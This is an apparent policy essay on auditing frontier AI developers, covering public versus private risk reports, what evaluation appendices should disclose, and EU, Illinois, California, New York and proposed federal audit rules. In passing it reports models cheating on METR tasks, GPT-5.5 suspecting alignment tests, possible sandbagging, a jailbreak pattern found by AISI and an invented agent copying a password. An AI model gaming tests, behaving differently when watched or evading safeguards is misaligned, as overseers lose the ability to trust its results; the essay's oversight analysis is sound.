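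Finally, an auditor who hopes to be invited back may hold back criticism of the company's redactions. METR acknowledged this pressure in November and was frank about Anthropic's redactions anyway. But when an auditor makes only mild complaints, readers can't be sure whether there was little to criticize or the auditor was being careful.

### The August risk report

A company can give the public and its auditor different impressions without redacting a finding. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had public and private versions, and METR read the private one as part of its assessment.

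In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was slightly below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

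The public sentence agrees with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not simply false, but Anthropic stated it too confidently. If the company thought its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, it must have put the chance of exceeding 2 at less than half. Suppose it was 40%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain and announces that it will stay dry has told people the likelier outcome, but has left out a risk they would reasonably want to know about.

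The difference mattered because Anthropic has thresholds meant to warn it when AI is speeding up research dangerously. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A reader who had seen only "not yet" in August would have had little reason to ask whether Anthropic had crossed either threshold.

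The omission may be innocent, since public versions are usually shorter and people who shorten documents tend to cut the qualifications first. But concern about helping competitors can't justify it, because they would learn almost nothing more from "probably not yet by a factor of 2, though possibly" than from "not yet by a factor of 2".

An auditor who has both versions can compare them claim by claim and report whether the public one has the same conclusions, stated with the same confidence. This takes little time and reveals no secrets. It would work best before publication, while the company can still restore a missing qualifier such as "possibly". METR's review came out in November, after the public had been relying on the August wording for months.

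## The technical appendix

Comparing a company's public and private reports shows whether the wording matches, but not whether the findings are right. Another expert needs the technical appendix to judge that. A good appendix lets the expert check a finding without repeating the audit, which might take months and require access the company no longer offers.

Suppose an audit's public summary includes the sentence "The model failed all 10 attempts to take over a simulated company network." The sentence leaves out details that readers need to judge whether the model is capable of this, but many would conclude that it isn't.

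### What ten failures can show

The formula for sampled records works here too, if $p$ is the model's chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent. Setting the chance of ten failures in a row to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker may need only one success, and running that model 50 times would give a 99.5% chance of at least one.

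This bound accounts only for chance. It applies to one task, one version of the model and one way of testing it, and changing any of these could turn the failures into successes.

### The model and its safeguards

Companies often use one name for several versions of a model. AISI, the British government's testing institute, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, one of its two simulated cyberattacks. AISI then reported that a later version with the same name completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The success rate on the other simulated attack rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. The earlier figure comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

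Luck might explain some of this. If each version had made ten attempts at Cooling Tower and they were equally good at it, the later version would have had all three successes about one time in ten. But the names did confuse people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some people thought Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen tests of the early version. That was true of the early version, but not of the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

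The appendix should also state which safeguards were on, since a filter may have caused the failures. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, and found that most reported only one. In their own tests, GPT-4o had strong dangerous abilities and also complied with many harmful requests, which is more worrying than either result alone.

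The testers' access belongs in the appendix too, including whether they could read the model's reasoning to look for sandbagging.

### How hard the testers tried

Drawing out a model's abilities, which testers call elicitation, takes skill and money. The results depend heavily on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model work through a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests of hacking skill, GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when its harness used compaction, which preserves the information the model still needs as its record of the work grows. Testers using a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

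The token budget can matter just as much. When AISI raised the limit in its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. Ten failures at the lower limit might include several attempts that ran out of tokens. OpenAI recommends that testers in this position describe their result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

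It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $50 and one in 20 works, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. Reporting only the 5% success rate would make the risk seem lower.

Tests of safeguards need similar effort. Expert attackers at AISI found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer many kinds of malicious requests. They then built a harness that reused the pattern over long tasks. Testers who had tried only simple prompts would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were.

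Elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers try 30 prompts and report the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to split their questions into three sets: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work badly for short tests. A test of 40 questions would leave only 8 to 12 for the final result. Testers should also record the settings they tried and discarded, so that an expert can see how much searching preceded the reported score.

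### Scoring, baselines and uncertainty

A test's format can hide a real gain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from several. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to pick every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. Still, readers of OpenAI's report had no way to know that the easier format might have stopped distinguishing between good models.

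A score also needs a baseline, usually the performance of human experts. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken the virology test in its harder format. Even so, it is a much better indication of danger than an improvement over earlier Gemini models.

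If another AI model graded the answers, the appendix should give that model's version and instructions, and state how often it agreed with human graders on a sample.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note by Canada's AI safety institute, explains why almost every score needs a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on other questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87 may therefore be no better. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting test scores can confuse different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty.

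The Canadian warning is sensible, but overlapping intervals don't settle which model is better. Suppose the rival got the same 83 questions right and four more. If the two models were equal, all four differences would favour the rival only one time in 16. That is weak evidence, but stronger than the two totals alone provide. An expert can find it only if the appendix gives the result for each question.

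### Failed runs and changes of plan

A model can fail an attempt for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may refuse to take part, the testers may have left out a file it needs, or a server may crash. If this happened in three of the ten attempts on the company network, only seven failures would count as evidence, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 26% to 35%.

Testers have to check the successes too. Cheating affected METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 and, later, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5.4 estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the tests. If the appendix lists the disqualified successes and the reasons, an expert with a stricter or looser view of cheating can recalculate the estimate.

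Deliberate failure is harder to rule out. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores seemed likely to lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. Publishing the scores without that figure would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

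Finally, an expert needs to know what the testers planned to do. If they planned 20 attempts but stopped after ten failures, the figure is misleading if they stopped because the result was convenient, but not if they ran out of money. Preregistration helps because testers write down and approve their objectives, their experiments and even a draft of the report before they receive the model. They can still change the plan if the appendix lists each change with its date and reason. The International Network's guide also recommends keeping full logs and labelling trial runs, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for a result or discards a bad result by calling it a debugging run.

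### Five reporting schemes

Researchers, governments and one developer have published schemes for recording all this.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of an assessment. An audit card covers who the assessors were, what they assessed and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. It also lists the conditions that would make the finding obsolete, such as further training of the model. Assessors need other guides for the technical details of a particular test.

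*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. One of the more demanding criteria requires a report to state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose those scores beforehand. In the standard's sample text, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score calls for further tests.

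STREAM grades only the reporting. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully, because readers can then see that the design is bad.

The International Network's guide has the most practical detail about running a test, and builds on a draft that NIST opened for public comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. But the guide covers only automated tests, and leaves out red-teaming and most of the problems specific to testing agents, which have been central to the audits of 2026. The Canadian note covers every kind of evaluation, but in more general terms.

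OpenAI's playbook deals best with agents. It recommends that a report describe the claim being tested, the content of the tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as cheating. The list surprisingly omits statistical uncertainty. It also omits who chose or paid the assessor, which is awkward because OpenAI is itself assessed by others.

| What the appendix records | Audit cards | STREAM | International Network | Canadian note | OpenAI playbook |
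| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model version | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards during the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a "setting" | Yes |
| Effort or budget | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Human baseline | No | Yes | Where useful | No | No |
| Statistical uncertainty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discarded settings | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor's ties to the developer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

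For an audit of dangerous abilities, it would make sense to combine STREAM for the test itself, OpenAI's list for the harness and budget, and audit cards for the assessors. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the International Network's members had not agreed on how flexible such templates should be. One compromise is to fix the headings but let assessors answer "not recorded" or "not applicable" with a reason. A small organisation could then finish the form quickly, and readers could see every gap.

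OpenAI also asks outside testers to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That is reasonable because many users work with Codex. But testers should also try other harnesses, because using only Codex will limit what they can find.

### How published reports measure up

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 to 2 points for each part of an audit card. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the assessors tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how assessors were chosen and paid (0.15). None stated when its findings would become obsolete.

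Developers wrote 13 of those reports about their own models, so a low mark for explaining how they chose an assessor isn't very surprising. All seven reports by outside bodies, including METR, Apollo Research and the British institute, also scored zero on that part, which is more troubling. METR has since improved a good deal, and published the main terms of its Hugging Face investigation in 2026.

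Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately and settled disagreements in a group. The companies could comment before the grades became final. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, or specified a result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

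The reports scored lower on individual tests than those combined figures suggest. Gemini's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Claude's met at most 11 of 23. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and STREAM's designers did the grading, so the scores partly reflect the designers' own priorities. But Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so typical reports were probably worse.

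*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study and has the bleakest findings. It used software to collect about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models from 30 organisations and check them for the basic facts needed to rerun a test, such as the limit on the length of an answer. At least one of these facts was missing for 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure. Every result from a test of agents lacked both the plan and the limits of the test. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, the developers' entries contained none of the basic facts, while the outsiders' contained 17% of them on average.

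Most of these results were ordinary benchmark scores, not audits, and the software may have missed facts that appear only in a paper's text. No result had a link to a preregistered plan, perhaps partly because few people knew there was a place to put one. But where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Without the missing settings, nobody can tell whether someone made a mistake or the organisations ran different tests.

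### Withholding dangerous details

Auditors have to withhold dangerous technical details, such as the exact instructions that got a model to design a pathogen. They still have to include enough detail for an expert to judge the work.

An auditor can often remove the dangerous words from a test question and keep its structure. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented question about making a pathogen more harmful, with the pathogen, the trait and the method blacked out. A reader can still see that the question requires genetic targets, detailed laboratory steps and a way to verify the result, and that it is of average difficulty for the test. The Canadian note also suggests explaining how the testers created and validated their questions, and publishing harmless imitations.

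Testers withhold ordinary questions because published ones can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. The Canadian institute thinks testers have to withhold a large share of the questions to reduce this risk much, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar practice material. Some new projects keep the developer from seeing the questions at all. NIST has begun testing models on data that their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which testers used secret questions on one of Google's models under a double-blind arrangement meant to protect both sides' secrets.

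#### Restricted appendices and second reviewers

The Canadian note recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, which needs full details of a weakness to fix it. An auditor can therefore put the dangerous material in a restricted appendix and list its headings in the public one, so other experts know what exists and whom to ask.

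STREAM lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about it. The statement is most useful if it answers a specific question, such as whether the withheld instructions were good enough to draw out the model's best work. A statement that only confirms the body has seen the material would give readers almost no information.

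An outside review can show how many of the findings it checked are real without revealing flaws that an attacker could use. For example, Anthropic says that by 2 November 2026 its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. But Anthropic prioritized the most serious flaws, so the 94% rate may not hold for the 31,590 that the firms had not reviewed.

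#### Cryptographic fingerprints

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

An auditor can publish the fingerprint of a withheld passage on the day of the report. If the passage is released later, anyone can compute its fingerprint and check that nobody has altered it. Anthropic does this with software flaws. Its public ledger had 7,349 fingerprints in early November, each for the details of one finding. Anthropic reveals those details once the software's maintainers have had time to respond.

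Fingerprinting would suit several parts of an appendix. Testers could fingerprint their plan before they receive the model, which would expose any later change to the plan without revealing the questions in advance. They could also fingerprint a secret set of questions so that a second team could prove it had used the same set.

A fingerprint hides a text only if the text is hard to guess. If the text is a number of successes from 0 to 10, a reader can compute all 11 fingerprints and see which one matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before computing the fingerprint, then revealing both later.

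The date also needs independent proof. Anthropic notes that the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint. An auditor could deposit each fingerprint with an outside body on the day it was made. This would also discourage someone from fingerprinting five different predictions and later revealing only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger partly guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries listed and marked as withdrawn.

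Even with these precautions, a fingerprint proves only that a text hasn't changed. If the auditor misread the logs in March, the fingerprint will still match the text containing the mistake, and someone with access to the restricted appendix will still have to find it.

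## Documents for regulators

An official at a public authority may be one of the few people who can open a restricted appendix. The official also needs the fuller regulator file, because they may have to order a fault repaired, find out who allowed it or defend a decision in court.

### What the file has to contain

An adequate regulator file needs nine parts, which together let an official identify the system the auditor examined, trace each conclusion to its evidence, see who decided what, and follow each repair until the company finishes it.

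| Part | What an official can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Version record | Identify the models, safeguards and settings the auditor examined, and when |
| Criteria | See which rule or promise the auditor applied, and who wrote it |
| Evidence index | Find the record behind each conclusion |
| Working papers | Check the auditor's samples, calculations and abandoned leads |
| Graded findings | Decide which faults to pursue first |
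| Management response | Learn whether the company accepts each finding, and why |
| Repair dates | Ask for proof on the day a repair falls due |
| Sign-off | Know which auditor and which executive answer for the file |
| Change log | See what changed between drafts, and at whose request |

Working papers can run to thousands of pages, so an official who doubts a conclusion needs an index to find the relevant pages. The index should also record who chose each piece of evidence, so that the official can quickly see if all the evidence for a conclusion came from a folder the company prepared.

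A company may persuade an auditor to downgrade a finding from "serious" to "minor" between drafts, sometimes for good reasons. The change log records the downgrade. Without it, the official would see only "minor" in the final text and have no reason to ask why the rating changed.

### One finding in three documents

The invented audit of an agent-monitoring system found that staff had missed the company's 24-hour limit for 9 of 61 weekend alerts. Suppose the company then hires more reviewers, and the auditor tests 40 new weekend alerts in October.

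| | Public summary | Technical appendix adds | Regulator file adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Staff were late with 9 of 61 weekend alerts | A likely range of 8% to 26% for all weekend alerts; delays of 26 to 61 hours; how the auditor timed them | The nine alerts, including one about an agent that had copied a password |
| Cause | Too few weekend reviewers | Alerts per reviewer on each day | Emails showing who cut the weekend shift in March, and why |
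| Repair | The company has hired reviewers | One of 40 alerts late in the retest | The promised date, the executive responsible and the hiring records |

A customer can learn from the summary not to rely on the company's weekend monitoring. An expert with the appendix might notice that the auditor measured delays from when the system raised an alert, while the company measures them from when the alert reaches a reviewer's queue. If only six alerts were late by the company's definition, the expert can recalculate the rate as 10% and decide which definition fits the promise better.

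The official can ask questions that neither of the others would think of. For example, if a finance director ordered the March cut, the official can ask whether other safety teams lost staff in the same round. The official can also ask what the agent did with the password during the 61 hours before anyone looked.

The official can also judge the repair. Only one alert in 40 was late in the retest, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 11%, so the official might ask for a larger retest before closing the matter.

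### The European Union's code of practice

The model report in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more like a regulator file than any other document that AI developers now have to produce. The code appeared in July 2025, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

A company that signs the chapter sends its model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report describes the model and its behavior. The company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and what conditions would invalidate its reasoning. It also has to supply any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality terms allow.

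The code requires independent external evaluation as well as the company's own tests. A company may skip the external evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an accepted reference model. It may also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The second exemption is understandable, because a rule that nobody can follow would only delay releases. But so few organisations can evaluate frontier models that companies may often qualify for it. The AI Office could ask companies that claim it whom they approached, when, and on what terms, since an evaluator might have declined because it was offered only three days' access.

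These duties under the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary audit can serve as the external evaluation if the auditor is qualified and independent and tested the model. An audit that covers only the company's management would not be enough, although it could support other parts of the model report.

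### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their main duties on companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York.

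Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A company that has had a voluntary audit can mention it when describing how much outsiders were involved in its assessments, but the audit doesn't satisfy any separate legal duty.

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, the reasons for them and possible improvements. The report, which the lead auditor signs, also covers the company's internal controls, the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest,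 and the names of everyone who worked on the audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why. It keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

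Illinois officials have no clear right to see more than the public does. They can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions as in the public version. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to receive full reports and working papers sometimes, because it exempted these documents from freedom-of-information requests. It didn't say how officials would get them. An investigator might obtain them through a lawsuit, though that would be slow.

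Under the Illinois Act, the auditor checks compliance only with the section on frameworks, risk disclosures and audits, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. A separate section covers incident reports, so an auditor could do everything the law requires without checking whether the company had concealed an incident.

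An audit in 2027 can't satisfy the Illinois requirement, which begins in 2028, but it would be useful practice. From 2028, a company could use one audit for both Illinois and the White House Accord if the audit met the stricter Illinois terms. Under those terms, neither the auditor nor the company can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could accept free use of the company's models, as METR does.

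### The proposed federal law

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Its prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

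The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

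These assessors would report at least every six months, on a tight timetable:

1. The assessor sends its report to the company and a Commerce Department official at the same moment.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the assessor in writing what it has done or will do about each recommendation.
3. Within another seven days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
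4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the official its response and the assessor's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The simultaneous delivery in the first step is valuable because it prevents the company from negotiating the findings down before the official sees them. The official could also demand the full report and supporting materials, and review any redaction that seemed too broad. If the assessor later decided that a reassuring conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a new report.

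The bill's standard is harder to defend. An assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who can tell whether a monitoring system works may have no special ability to estimate the value of faster drug discovery. A company could also justify a greater risk of disaster by predicting larger benefits, which it has a strong incentive to do. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to audit.

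The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in this area, a provision written with the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. If the bill passed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

### Where the rules overlap

The three state laws overlap enough that one framework and one set of incident procedures could meet much of what all three require. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law largely tracks the other two, apart from its audits. The laws differ most in what officials receive from an outside check.

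| | EU code | California and New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (not law) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside check | Evaluation, with exemptions | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Yearly audit; continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| Main criteria | Company's framework, within the code's terms | Company's framework | Company's framework and the law's disclosure rules | Company's framework for audits; a licensed assessor's plan for assessments |
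| Full outside report to officials | If confidentiality terms allow | No | No clear right | Yes |
| Working papers to officials | AI Office can request documents from the company | No routine duty | No clear right | On request, for assessments |
| Company's response to findings | States whether outside evaluators affected its decision | No | No | Yes, for assessments |
| Fixed repair dates | No | No | No | No |
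| Can a voluntary audit serve? | Yes, if it includes a suitable evaluation | Only as something to disclose | Yes, if it meets the legal terms | For audits, on similar terms; assessors need a licence |

The last gap is the easiest to fill, because a voluntary audit contract can require a date for each repair and a retest afterwards, even though none of these rules does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed included compulsory repairs and a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed safety checks.

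### Audits under the Digital Services Act

European officials already receive documents of this kind about online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act governs matters such as how platforms moderate content and explain their recommendations. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year.

The auditor writes an audit report. If the result is not fully positive, the company has a month to write an audit implementation report, which states how it will carry out each recommendation or why it won't. The company sends both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit, according to EU Reporter. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, allows the company to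 remove confidential information from the published versions. Google (2025), for instance, labels its published implementation report a "Non-Confidential Version".

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out what goes into the audit report, and it covers most of the nine parts of a regulator file. The auditor lists each team member and their work, attaches the contract with the company, and describes its planned methods and any later changes to them. It justifies its sample sizes and attaches its test results. It gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for every legal duty, and includes time frames with its recommendations. If it can't reach reasonable assurance, it has to explain why.

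AI auditors could copy much of this. If a developer attached the contract to its audit report, outsiders could read many of the details about scope, payment and publication that they now have to piece together from press reports.

#### What the first audits found

The first reports, due in November 2024, looked damning. KPMG, which was one of the auditors, counted negative results for 18 of the 19 services. But under the regulation, one negative conclusion makes the auditor's overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. Suppose a company has 40 duties and a 95% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is

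$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13,$$

so even this fairly diligent company would fail 87% of the time. An official learns much more from the separate conclusions. In the next round, which covered 23 services, auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the first 19 reports and found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in the public disclosures of nearly all the platforms. This is good evidence for auditing, since the platforms had published inaccurate figures despite a legal duty to be transparent.

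She was less impressed by how the auditors worked. Most relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing. EY, one of the largest accounting firms, carried out nine of the 19 audits. Many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited.

In an example that Zornetta cites, FTI Consulting audited the social network X by reviewing its internal processes and concluded that X was meeting its duties to outside researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The auditor and the Commission may have looked at different periods or applied different standards, but an official who had treated the audit as proof of compliance would have dropped a case that ended in a fine.

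#### Benchmarks that the company chooses

The most serious weakness is that auditors base their criteria on benchmarks supplied by the companies, which use the same benchmarks to monitor their own compliance. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too low can comment on it, but if the company meets the benchmark, the European Commission tells the auditor to record "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

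A platform that must handle complaints promptly could define "promptly" as within 60 days and pass by answering nearly all of them in 55. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the publication of such benchmarks among the useful parts of the first reports. That seems right, because readers can see how little a pass means if the report includes the benchmark.

The Illinois audits will have a similar weakness because developers write the frameworks that auditors check. The FRONTIER Act would help by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Until then, an auditor could report separately, for each duty, whether the company met its own benchmark and whether that benchmark was reasonable. A regulator could then challenge a bad benchmark without disputing the auditor's facts.

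### Legal privilege

American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers after something goes wrong, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report from anyone who sues them. AI developers may be tempted to commission audits the same way, but they can't be sure that privilege would protect the reports.

In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a very similar one for business reasons. A developer that publicly promises and commissions an audit every year would have trouble claiming that the audit exists only to prepare for a lawsuit.

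The auditor's own papers may be even less protected from disclosure. In 1984, the US Supreme Court refused to protect an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities, partly because an independent auditor has responsibilities to the public as well as to its client. Most federal appeals courts have held that a company that gives a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else.

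The best solution is to keep two sets of documents. The auditor's facts, tests and conclusions go into the regulator file, and the company accepts that a court may see them. Lawyers' advice about what those findings mean for the company stays in separate letters that the auditor never receives. If a company makes the whole audit privileged, it loses much of the audit's benefit, because it can hardly cite a report in public and refuse to show it in court.

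### Freedom-of-information requests

A company that trusts a regulator with confidential documents may still worry that a competitor will request copies. The Illinois General Assembly addressed this by exempting incident reports, full audit reports and auditors' working papers from the state's freedom-of-information law. However, the exemption covers only audits under the new legal duty, so a company that volunteers an audit report in 2027 would have to rely on ordinary trade-secret protections.

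The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has a similar gap. It exempts assessments of the largest developers from freedom-of-information requests, but its section on yearly compliance audits has no such exemption. Companies would still have to send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of documents they had published with redactions.

Some companies avoid the problem by letting officials read a file on the company's premises without taking a copy. This protects secrets well, but if an official wants to recheck a worrying page six months later, the company has the only copy and may have changed it. The official could detect any change by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of the original file.

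A complete exemption also protects the regulator from embarrassment, because journalists can't use a records request to find out whether it received a report of a serious fault and did nothing. From 2029, Illinois will require its agency to report each year on safety incidents, without naming companies, but not on audit findings. The agency could easily add the number of serious findings and the number of overdue repairs, neither of which would help a competitor or an attacker.

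### Findings that nobody repairs

In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks and to pay for an audit that describes any material deviations from the law. Developers must publish the audit report, including any evidence it contains that they broke the law.

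Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Illinois law, but people who are harmed may still be able to sue on other grounds. If the invented company had left its weekend shift understaffed for a year after the audit, and an agent had then used a stolen password to damage a hospital's systems, the hospital's lawyers would start with the audit's finding about that shift.

When regulators can read audit documents, companies may repair faults quickly, as intended, or try to keep them out of the documents. To hide or play down faults, a company may narrow the audit's scope, ask for oral briefings or choose an auditor who uses gentle language. The law can encourage repair by treating a fault more leniently if the company reports it and fixes it by an agreed date, and more harshly if the company misses that date without a good reason.

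The size of the penalty matters too. If the repair costs $5 million, a company could save money by paying the Illinois fine for a first violation instead. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking a framework is up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, which could exceed the cost of the repair within a week.

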